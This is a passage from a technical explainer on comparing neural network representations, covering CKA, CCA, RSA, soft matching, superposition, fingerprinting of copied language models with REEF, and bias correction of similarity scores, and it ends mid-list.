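Replacing R with RA and B with A⁻¹B therefore leaves the output unchanged. For example, if the next layer multiplies its weight for the first unit by 3/4 and its weight for the second by 4/3, it receives the same totals from Z as from X. X and Z then arguably differ only by convention, like lengths in feet and metres. *SVCCA* also gives a more practical reason for the invariance, that it permits comparisons between layers with no natural alignment, such as those of networks with different designs.

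Kornblith and colleagues answered that training is sensitive to scale even if a finished network can compensate for it. In a linear model, gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, the result depends on how much the inputs varied along each direction. Rotating the activations, by contrast, leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged, provided the initial weights have no preferred direction.

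Separately trained networks tend to share their largest principal components, the directions of greatest variation. These components also largely determine the distances between inputs, and several successful methods for generating images rely on such distances. CCA would give the same score to two networks that agreed only on their largest components as to two that agreed only on their smallest.

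The difference is easiest to see in the formulas. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the principal directions of the two layers, each written as a list of n numbers with length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the amounts of variation along them. If p₁ is the number of units in the narrower layer, then

CCA (squared) = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up squared overlaps between directions, but CKA weights each overlap by the variation along the two directions. In both X and Z, the larger component has 12.96 units of variation and the smaller has 3.70. The squared overlap is 0.81 between the two larger components, 0.81 between the two smaller ones, and 0.19 between each larger component and the other network's smaller one. CCA adds up these four overlaps to get 2, then divides by the number of units, also 2, to give 1. CKA gives the overlap between the larger components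 a weight of 168 and the overlap between the smaller ones a weight of 14. The result is 0.91, because the larger components are not perfectly aligned.

Kornblith and colleagues also showed that CCA and linear CKA are two ends of a continuum. Canonical ridge, a variant of CCA, penalises large weights, which reduces the influence of low-variance directions. With no penalty, canonical ridge is ordinary CCA. As the penalty grows, a suitably normalised version of canonical ridge approaches linear CKA.

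This suggests that each side is right about a different question. Stretching is irrelevant to what information a later layer could extract if it could use any weights, so CCA or regression is appropriate for that question as long as there are many more inputs than units. Stretching matters, however, if we want to know how a network arranges its inputs or which information is easy to learn from.

The argument about the next layer also covers more transformations than a real network could undergo. A layer of ReLU units never outputs a negative number, so most rotated or mixed versions of its activations could not have come from such a layer. Klabunde and colleagues describe variants of Procrustes and CKA that Charles Godfrey and others designed for ReLU networks. These variants ignore reordering of units and separate rescaling of each unit by a positive factor, since these changes have the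 same effect whether they are applied before or after a ReLU.

### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check to compare the measures. If two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4 per cent. For every layer of each network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in each of the other networks, and counted how often it was the corresponding one. They excluded the final layer of class scores, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would have been right 11 per cent of the time.

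They repeated the test on ten Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which they had trained to translate English into German. Each had 12 sublayers, so guessing would have been right 8 per cent of the time. They recorded activations at four points within each sublayer, and the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across those points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks (% correct) | Transformers (% correct) |
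|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not tested |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
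| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA was almost always right, while most of the CCA measures did little better than guessing. Changing SVCCA's 99 per cent threshold didn't help. Averaging the CCA correlations was much worse than guessing, probably because CCA can find a match in more directions in a wider layer, so the same wide layers were repeatedly chosen as the best match. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the final division, was right only 22.2 per cent of the time. Much of CKA's success therefore came from correcting for the size of the activations.

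The results were much closer on Transformers, where CCA did well and beat linear CKA at some points in the sublayer. All the Transformer layers had the same width, and the researchers compared them on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than the number of units. CCA's failure on the convolutional networks therefore seems to come more from the layers' large and unequal widths than from a general inability to detect similar representations.

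One detail in the Transformers does support the argument about scale. Within each sublayer, the network multiplies each unit's activation by a factor learned for that unit. This step doesn't affect CCA, so its accuracy was the same before and after, at 87.8 per cent for the squared version. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. The learned factors evidently carried information that distinguished the sublayers consistently across networks.

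The test assumes that corresponding layers should be the most similar, which is reasonable for networks of the same design. But a measure only has to rank layers correctly to pass, so the test doesn't show whether a CKA of 0.9 indicates close agreement.

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to look for faults in a network's design. When they repeated the layers of a convolutional network eight times, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding almost nothing.

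They also computed CKA separately for the images in each class and averaged the results, a check that bears on the problem of shared labels in Laakso and Cottrell's experiments. The scores were similar to those for all the images together, so the agreement between these networks went beyond sorting images into the same ten groups. However, in the layer just before the class scores, the networks shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

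Earlier studies had suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks have little in common. CKA gave researchers a more intuitive answer. It also requires no fitted transformation, works for layers of any width, and takes little computation. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, lists CKA among the most commonly used. The 2019 paper had more than 1,600 citations by 2025 (Williams, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, 2025).

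### CKA is RSA with a centring step

RSA and CKA are clearly related, but they usually give different numbers and became popular in fields that seldom cite each other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* called them closely related in 2021. In *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (2024), the neuroscientist Alex Williams proved that a form of RSA becomes identical to CKA once it includes a centring step. Statisticians had already published essentially the same result in another context, but researchers who compare neural representations had largely overlooked it.

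The proof needs only the formula for a squared distance. If D is the matrix of squared Euclidean distances and K is the Gram matrix of the same representation, then

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Centring D means subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant down column j, leaving −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The same holds for the other network, and multiplying both matrices by −2 does not change the cosine between them. The cosine between the two centred distance matrices is therefore exactly linear CKA.

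Subtracting row and column averages is different from subtracting a single average from the whole list of distances, as Pearson correlation does. The two operations can lead to very different scores, even for the same distances:

| Dissimilarity | Comparison | X and Z | V and W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Pearson correlation | 0.5 | −1 |
| Squared distance | Pearson correlation | 0.62 | −1 |
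| Squared distance | Cosine, no centring | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Squared distance | Cosine after centring rows and columns (linear CKA) | 0.91 | 0 |
| Distance | Cosine after centring rows and columns | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The last row is the square of distance correlation, which is unrelated to Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances despite the similar name.

The one-unit networks V and W from earlier have uncorrelated activations. V places a and b farthest apart, while W gives them identical responses, so any correlation between their distances is −1. Without centring, the cosine is 0.33. Williams points out that this is the lowest value three points in a plane can produce, so uncentred scores can look reasonably high even when the networks are as different as the measure allows. Centring extends the range down to zero, but Williams leaves open whether it is always desirable.

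The proof works for any kernel, as long as the dissimilarity has the form Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. With correlation as the kernel, this form gives 2(1 − correlation), which is twice a dissimilarity commonly used in RSA. The factor of 2 does not affect the cosine. The RBF kernel gives 2 − 2k, which rises with distance and then levels off. Williams connects this to topological RSA, a recent variant that deliberately flattens large distances to emphasise which inputs are neighbours.

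Statistical results for one method now apply to the other. Cortes and colleagues had shown how the error in centred alignment shrinks as the number of examples grows, and their bounds also apply to RSA with centring. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies the distance between two centred Gram matrices instead of the angle, partly because CKA has no unbiased estimator, and uses the equivalence to extend its results to the corresponding form of RSA.

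The equivalence doesn't cover every version of RSA. Williams set aside versions that compare only the rank order of dissimilarities, as Spearman's correlation does, because they are hard to analyse mathematically. Laakso and Cottrell's measure isn't covered either, because it uses unsquared distances and subtracts a single overall average.

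## What do relational measures leave out by design?

RSA and CKA reduce a layer to a table of relations among inputs. Many different sets of units produce the same table, so researchers can't use it to work out what any single unit did.

### Individual units

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds only to vertical edges and one that responds only to horizontal edges. Its activations are (1, 0) for a vertical edge, (0, 1) for a horizontal edge and (0, 0) for a blank image. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0). The distances between the three activations stay the same, but each unit now responds to both kinds of edge.

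Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, applied a random rotation to the first layer of the image classifier AlexNet. Many of the layer's 64 filters are recognisable edge detectors, and these almost entirely disappeared after the rotation. CKA and Procrustes still give the original and rotated layers a perfect score, provided the activations are taken before the layer's ReLU.

Khosla and Williams wanted a measure that still ignores the order of the units but is sensitive to rotation. Their soft matching distance extends one-to-one matching to layers of different widths. Each of the N units in one layer starts with 1/N of the total weight, and each of the M units in the other must end up with 1/M. The method then finds the cheapest way to move the weight, where the cost of moving it from unit i to unit j is the squared difference between their activations over all the inputs.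 If Pᵢⱼ is the weight moved, and rᵢ and sⱼ are the two units' columns of activations, the distance is

√(min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − sⱼ‖²).

When the two layers have the same number of units, the plan that minimizes the total squared difference pairs the units one to one. When one layer has three units and the other has six, each of the three can split its weight between two partners. A related score uses correlations instead of squared differences, with the plan that maximizes their weighted average.

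Soft matching requires all the weight to be used up, which prevents a very wide layer from looking similar to almost everything. Suppose layers A and B have three units each and nothing in common, while layer C has six units, copied from both. If we match each unit in A or B to its best partner in C, both layers get a perfect score with C, although they score zero with each other. Soft matching gives C a score of 0.5 with each of them, because half of C's units have no good partner in A and the other half have none in B.

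### Do networks share preferred axes?

Khosla and Williams rotated one image classifier's activations a little at a time and measured its soft matching score with another network. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers. This happened when the two networks differed only in their starting weights, and also when they differed in design or training images. The result suggests that the orientation of a network's activation space is not arbitrary, because if it were, rotation would not systematically lower the score.

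They suggest that the ReLU is responsible, because it acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs changes what it does.

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from brains. It finds that preferred axes are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, and that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring. Wiring matters because a brain region receives connections from only some of the neurons in another region, as *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) also points out. Information spread thinly over a million neurons may therefore be present in the distances that relational measures compare but inaccessible to the receiving region.

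Language models are a harder case because their layers add their results to a running total, the residual stream, and no function like ReLU acts on its units one by one. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used part of a set of 627 sentences to match each unit in one model to its most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences.

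The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs of models, so the difference is probably real, but it is small. The best rotation found did far better than the original axes. Rotation also lowered the average correlation when models were matched to individual voxels in human brain scans, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

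Most of the preference for particular axes seems to come from training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random seed and the order of their data, the advantage of the original axes grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 after it. Adam, a common training algorithm, may be one cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately, which makes its updates depend on the choice of axes. On this evidence, a rotation-invariant comparison of language models misses a real but minor form of agreement. It misses more in image networks, whose original axes are much closer to the best rotation.

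### How a population divides the work

Some neuroscientists object more broadly that RSA and CKA concern only decoding, or what a later stage could read out of a population of neurons. The measures capture little about encoding, or how the individual neurons respond. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, study encoding by treating each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to all the stimuli. Neurons in the mouse retina form separate clusters that correspond to known cell types, while those in the primary visual cortex form a smooth continuum.

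Bertram and colleagues tested whether standard measures would detect such a difference by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Half of the networks had a second training goal, which encouraged units that respond most strongly to the same digit to respond more similarly. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 per cent of images correctly. The table compares each kind with ordinary networks, averaged over 20 training runs, and gives their accuracy on heavily blurred images.

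| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The fourth row uses the Gromov–Wasserstein method to match units, whereas Kawakita and colleagues had used it to match colours. It detected the change, but the other three similarity measures did not, even though the clustered networks had more sharply specialised units and used more separate pathways for different digits.

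The change was easy to miss in this task because shared labels alone can produce a high relational score, as they could with Laakso and Cottrell's colours. Accuracy on blurred images also fell only modestly. But the experiment shows that a CKA of 0.976 does not imply similar internal mechanisms.

Bertram and colleagues also compared whole populations of neurons, recorded from the mouse retina and visual cortex, with random samples of the same neurons. A sample of 5 per cent was enough for RSA and CKA scores near the maximum. A high score between a brain region and a model could therefore depend on a small part of either.

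### Directions with little variance

The second kind of loss concerns the size of a feature rather than its location. Consider two networks with two units each and four inputs:

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| 4 | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The first unit is identical in both networks and has nine times the variance of the second. The second units are uncorrelated. If each network answers "yes" when its second unit is positive, the two networks give the same answer to inputs 1 and 2 and opposite answers to inputs 3 and 4, so they agree no more often than they would by chance.

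Because linear CKA weights each squared overlap by the variance along both directions, the shared direction counts for 9 × 9 = 81 and the other for 1 × 1 = 1. The overlap is 1 along the shared direction and 0 along the other, so

CKA = (81 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (81 + 1) = 0.988.

The correlation of distances is no better, at 0.99. More generally, if one direction holds a share q of the variance in each network, and the two networks' values along it are uncorrelated, CKA is (1 − q)² / [(1 − q)² + q²].

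| Share of variance in the direction that differs | Linear CKA | Procrustes (cosine) | CCA (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Procrustes does not square the variances, so its score falls linearly with q, while under CCA the networks share one of two directions.

In this example, dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation would reveal the disagreement, lowering CKA to 0.5. But this works only because the small feature has its own unit. If we first rotate both networks' activations by 45 degrees, every unit contains the same mixture of large and small features, and the division doesn't change the score.

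Kornblith and colleagues favoured the directions with the most variance, but a feature's variance can be a poor guide to its importance. According to *Representation Biases*, networks represent some features more strongly than others because of their complexity, how common they are in the training data or where they occur in a sequence. In large language models, for instance, linear features tend to dominate the representations, although the models also weakly represent many nonlinear ones. A comparison between a model and a brain could therefore depend mostly on which features the model represents strongly.

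### Features that share units

A network may also represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and the overlap causes little interference if only a few features are active at a time.

Two networks can pack the same features differently. Suppose features a, b and c vary independently and by equal amounts, and two networks with two units each store them like this:

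| Network | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| P | a + 0.71c | b + 0.71c |
| Q | a + 0.71b | c + 0.71b |

When a single feature is active, anyone who knows how the network packs its features can tell which one it is. In P, for example, c is the feature that activates both units equally. Both networks therefore represent all three features, but in P, a and b are unrelated and c is partly similar to each, while in Q, a and c are unrelated and b is partly similar to each. Linear CKA between the two networks is 0.8. With a third unit, each network could have stored every feature separately, and the score would have been 1.

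Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If A is the matrix that packs a network's features into units, then G = AᵀA records how much each pair of features overlaps. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear CKA and the form of RSA that correlates dot products both approach the cosine between the two networks' G matrices as the number of inputs grows. The score then depends only on how the networks pack their features, even when both have identical features.

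If both networks pack n features into m units at random, with weights drawn from a normal distribution, the theory predicts a similarity score of about m/(m + n + 1). With 1,000 features and 100 units, the score is only 0.09, but the features may still be recoverable. Liu and colleagues use a rule from signal processing to estimate that recovery takes roughly k ln(n/k) units, where k is the number of features active at once. For 10 active features out of 1,000, that is about 46 units, fewer than the 100 available.

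Superposition can also reverse a ranking. Two networks that each store ten features separately and share nine of them score 0.9, which is higher than the 0.8 for P and Q, even though P and Q share all their features. Liu and colleagues found many such reversals in simulations.

One proposal is to compare the features themselves, which researchers can estimate with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In simulations where the true features were known, autoencoders given only the activations recovered most of the lost similarity, provided there were enough units for recovery to be possible.

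The evidence from real networks is weaker. For most pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP, linear regression predicted one model's activations better from the other model's autoencoder features than from that other model's raw activations. We would expect this under superposition. But Liu and colleagues had trained the autoencoders partly to rebuild each model's activations from the other's, and had used twice as many features as units. Both choices would help the features predict well even if superposition had little to do with it.

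The theory also assumes that separate networks pack their features in unrelated ways. The evidence for preferred axes suggests that training may lead networks to pack them similarly. To the extent that it does, relational scores will fall less than the theory predicts.

### Recognising a copied model

Relational measures ignore how a model's units are arranged, which is an advantage when someone may have rearranged them on purpose. For example, a company might modify a language model with public weights and present it as its own. Comparing the weights directly is an unreliable way to detect this, because the company can reorder the units without affecting the model's output.

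*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recognises such derived models by running 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, through both models and computing linear CKA between their activations at layer 18. Models derived from Llama 2 7B scored an average of 0.997 with the original, while unrelated models averaged 0.22. The next table compares REEF with the cosine similarity between the models' weights.

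| Change to the model | CKA with the source | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.998 | 0.03 |
| Further training on 700 billion tokens | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| Pruning from 7 to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0 |
| Removal of individual weights | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Averaging of three models' weights | 0.94–0.96 | 0.999 |
| Reordering of units | 1 | 0 |
| Scaling of all activations by 0.8 | 1 | 0.999 or more |

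The perfect scores in the last two rows follow from CKA's invariances. The other scores are experimental findings about how little the changes in those rows disturb the relations among inputs. A copyist who knew about REEF could train a model specifically to lower its REEF score, but when Zhang and colleagues tried this, the model lost its ability to use language. Their proof about scaling covers only a single factor applied to every unit. They did not test a different factor for each unit, which would alter the distances.

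REEF did less well with a model trained to combine the outputs of three others. It gave that model a similarity score of 0.9996 with Llama 2 7B, but only 0.67 and 0.62 with the other two source models.

Those middling scores are a problem because, in later tests, unrelated models scored just as highly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied REEF to the base and instruction-trained versions of seven language models. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.84, but unrelated pairs averaged 0.72, and the two ranges overlapped. Correcting for small-sample bias lowered both averages, but the ranges still overlapped. After the correction, the base version of Qwen3 1.7B was slightly more similar to an older, separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than to its own instruction-trained version (0.674).

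REEF still seems useful for ranking suspects. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 34 models, and it ranked the right model first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. A derived pair scored higher than an unrelated pair about 95 per cent of the time. So CKA withstands most of the changes someone would make to a copied model, but its score cannot prove copying, because the relations it preserves may also arise in models with no common origin.

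### Discarding exact distances

Some researchers think ordinary RSA keeps too much detail about distances. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) argue that very small distances mostly reflect measurement noise, while differences among very large ones may be quirks of an individual brain or network. Once two stimuli are far enough apart for a later stage to distinguish them perfectly, moving them farther apart doesn't help it do so.

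Their method, topological RSA, sets a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and replaces each distance d as follows:

- If d is at most l, it becomes 0.
- If d is between l and u, it becomes (d − l)/(u − l).
- If d is at least u, it becomes 1.

The comparison then proceeds as in ordinary RSA. If the lower threshold l is zero and the upper threshold u is the largest distance, only the scale changes. If the thresholds are close together, the table records little more than which inputs are neighbours. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap similarly keeps only each input's closest neighbours.

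For example, suppose two networks each place four inputs along a line:

| Network | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 12 |
| Second | 0 | 0.2 | 12 | 5 |

In both networks, a and b are neighbours, and c and d are far from everything else. But c and d have swapped places, so the correlation between the two networks' distances is only 0.05. If we set l to 1 and u to 4, the distance between a and b becomes 0 and every other distance becomes 1 in both networks, which makes the two tables identical.

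Lin and Kriegeskorte set the thresholds as percentiles because brains and models have no common unit of distance. They tested the method on brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They tried to identify which of eight visual regions a person's data came from, using the other people's data. They got the best result by treating the smallest 40 per cent of distances as equal to one another, and likewise the largest 35 per cent.

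Topological RSA did not perform significantly better than ordinary RSA. The loss of information roughly cancelled the gain in robustness. Settings that kept only the very closest neighbours did worse. Lin and Kriegeskorte also tested ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, trained from different starting weights, and added noise to the distances. Topological RSA again matched ordinary RSA at identifying corresponding layers.

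One variant of RSA measures distance along a chain of neighbours instead of in a straight line. For example, one layer might arrange its inputs in a figure of eight, while another has nearly the same shape except that the strands narrowly miss each other at the crossing. Straight-line distances are almost identical in the two layers, but in the first, a chain can pass through the crossing, which shortens the path between many pairs of inputs. The variant therefore easily distinguishes the two shapes, which ordinary RSA treats as nearly the same.

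## When does a score reflect the sample rather than the networks?

Networks X and Z of the three-input example have a CKA of 0.91, which sounds like close agreement. To judge the figure, we can work out what the same two networks would score if we matched their inputs wrongly. Three inputs allow six pairings, including the correct one:

| Inputs of Z paired with a, b, c of X | Linear CKA | Correlation of distances |
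|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (correct) | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| b, a, c | 0.65 | −0.5 |
| c, b, a | 0.65 | −0.5 |
| b, c, a | 0.53 | −1 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0 |

The average is the measure's null baseline, the score to expect when the two representations are unrelated. For CKA, the baseline is 0.76 and one of the wrong pairings scores higher than the correct one, so the correct pairing's score of 0.91 is unremarkable.

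The correlation of distances averages zero over the six pairings because it subtracts the mean distance from each list. The pairings match every distance in X with every distance in Z equally often. The deviations from the mean sum to zero in each list, so their products also sum to zero across the pairings.

CKA has no such cancellation because a Gram matrix has a diagonal, whose entries are squared lengths and so can't be negative. However we pair the inputs, CKA multiplies the diagonal entries of one matrix by those of the other, and these products raise the score. A list of distances doesn't contribute these terms because it leaves out the distance from each input to itself.

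Even when the baseline is zero, a positive score can be weak evidence of a relation. Three of the six pairings give a correlation of at least 0.5, so X and Z's correlation of 0.5 is no better evidence than their score of 0.91.

### Why wide layers score higher

The average CKA over all pairings has a simple formula. Centring makes the rows of each Gram matrix add up to zero, which fixes the average of the off-diagonal entries once we know the diagonal. If n is the number of inputs, the average works out as

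√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1), where D = (ΣKᵢᵢ)² / ΣKᵢⱼ²

for each network. D is the effective number of dimensions, also called the participation ratio. It equals the number of directions in which the activations vary if they vary equally in all of them, and is smaller if a few directions dominate. For X and Z, D is 150²/14,724 = 1.53, and dividing by 2 gives 0.76.

The baseline is therefore high when a layer varies in many directions relative to the number of inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for matrices of independent random numbers. If both layers have p units, it reduces to p/(p + n + 1). With 1,024 inputs, it gives these baselines:

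| Units in each layer | Expected CKA of unrelated random layers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 |

Real layers usually have lower baselines than this because most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. In the REEF tests of copied language models, for instance, unrelated models had an average similarity score of 0.22 with only 200 inputs, although their layers had thousands of units.

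*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows mathematically that CKA's baseline grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of units to inputs, until it levels off. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap has a baseline of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this baseline is about 0.01 however many units the networks have. In simulations with unrelated data, RSA scores also stayed near zero.

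Width inflates the score of related networks too. Suppose each unit in one layer correlates at 0.5 with its counterpart in the other and with nothing else. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.5² = 0.25. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.63 if the layers have 1,000 units and 0.85 if they have 4,000. A researcher comparing these scores might conclude that the wider networks agree more, though only the number of units differs.

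Searching for the best match between layers can inflate scores further. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs. If none of the layers were related, about 51 pairs would still pass a test that lets through 5 per cent of chance results. The highest score tends to rise with depth because deeper networks have more pairs to compare. Deeper networks also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width often occur together.

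### Calibrating a score by shuffling

The same paper proposes a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. It extends the label-shuffling test that neuroscientists use in RSA:

1. Compute the score for the two representations with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, which breaks the pairing but leaves its geometry intact, and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
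3. Put the original score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the value that cuts off the top 5 per cent. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores. Call it τ.
4. Compute a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original, adding 1, and dividing by 201.
5. If the original score s is no higher than τ, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), for a measure whose maximum is 1.

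For example, a CKA of 0.7 becomes 0.5 if τ is 0.4, and 0 if τ is 0.75. A perfect score remains 1.

When researchers report the highest score among many layer pairs, they have to repeat the search for that maximum on shuffled data. For each repetition, they apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recompute all the pairs, and keep the highest score. They then compare the observed maximum with 200 maxima from shuffled data. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the maximum still grows with the number of layers.

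In simulations with unrelated data, ordinary CKA rose with width while the calibrated version stayed at zero, and no more than 5 per cent of results passed the test by chance. The correction also varied with width in real networks, where τ correlated at 0.88 with the total number of units across pairs of image models run on the same 1,024 images. Calibration takes little compute because shuffling only rearranges an existing Gram matrix. Two hundred shuffles of linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card. After calibration, much of the evidence that large models are converging on one global geometry disappeared.

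The permutation test assumes that all pairings would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. This assumption fails when inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos. Researchers then need to shuffle in a way that preserves the grouping, for example by moving all the frames of one video together.

The calibrated score measures how far a result exceeds chance with these particular inputs, and it depends on the 5 per cent cut-off, so it also has no simple interpretation as an amount of similarity. It doesn't estimate what CKA would have been with unlimited inputs.

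### Correcting the estimate

Corrected estimators aim at that underlying value. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repeated samples equals the true value. In 2012, Le Song and others published an unbiased estimator of HSIC, the quantity that CKA divides by its maximum. If K̃ and L̃ are the two uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, the estimator is

[ΣK̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (ΣK̃ᵢⱼ)(ΣL̃ᵢⱼ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σᵢ(ΣⱼK̃ᵢⱼ)(ΣⱼL̃ᵢⱼ)/(n − 2)] / [n(n − 3)].

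The first term compares the two tables without their diagonals, and the other two account for centring. Using this estimator for all three HSIC values in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA. Debiased CKA needs at least four inputs, so it cannot be used on the example of X and Z. It can also be negative, because scores for unrelated layers now scatter around zero.

Murphy and colleagues showed how much this matters for brain data, where researchers typically have few stimuli and many measurements. They compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain scans of three people viewing 720 images and with magnetic recordings of three people viewing 1,854 images. As controls, they shuffled the order of the brain responses or replaced them with random numbers.

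Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers. In both classifiers, it rose from layer to layer in the same way for real and shuffled responses, so the rise alone is not evidence about how the brain processes images. Responses in the correct order scored slightly higher than shuffled ones for the brain scans, but no higher for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls. For the real responses, it was slightly positive for the brain scans and zero for the magnetic recordings.

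In the simulations of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, debiased CKA agreed closely with the calibrated score. Researchers who only want to remove the effect of having too few inputs can therefore use either.

### When the units are a sample too

An electrode array records perhaps a thousand sites in a brain region with many millions of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that missing units lower debiased CKA, while having too few inputs raises ordinary CKA.

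The cause is again a comparison of something with itself. As the earlier identity showed, CKA's numerator adds up squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. The denominator does the same within each network, so it includes each unit's product with itself, which is always large. With few units, these self-comparisons make up much of the denominator and drag the score down. If q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded units, and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the full populations, then

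average score ≈ true CKA / √[(1 + (D₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/q₂)].

Suppose two populations have identical geometry, each with 300 effective dimensions, and we record 200 units from each. The true CKA is 1, but debiased CKA averages about 0.40. Shuffle calibration can't correct this, because subtracting a baseline never raises a score.

Chun and colleagues therefore built an estimator that leaves out the products of units with themselves and of inputs with themselves. In their simulations, it recovered a true CKA of 1 from small samples of units. A slight bias remains because CKA divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

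Unlike debiased CKA, the Chun estimator measures similarity between the whole populations from which the units were sampled. When a researcher has recorded every unit in each artificial layer and wants to compare the layers as they are, there are no missing units to correct for. In the simulations in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the estimator stayed near its maximum for related data regardless of width, far above the other two corrected scores, and varied widely for unrelated data.

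### Centered Kernel Distance

Xiong and colleagues proved in November 2026 that the remaining bias is unavoidable, because CKA has no unbiased estimator. Their proof uses a simple family of networks:

1. In the first network, every unit responds to the inputs according to the same curve, f.
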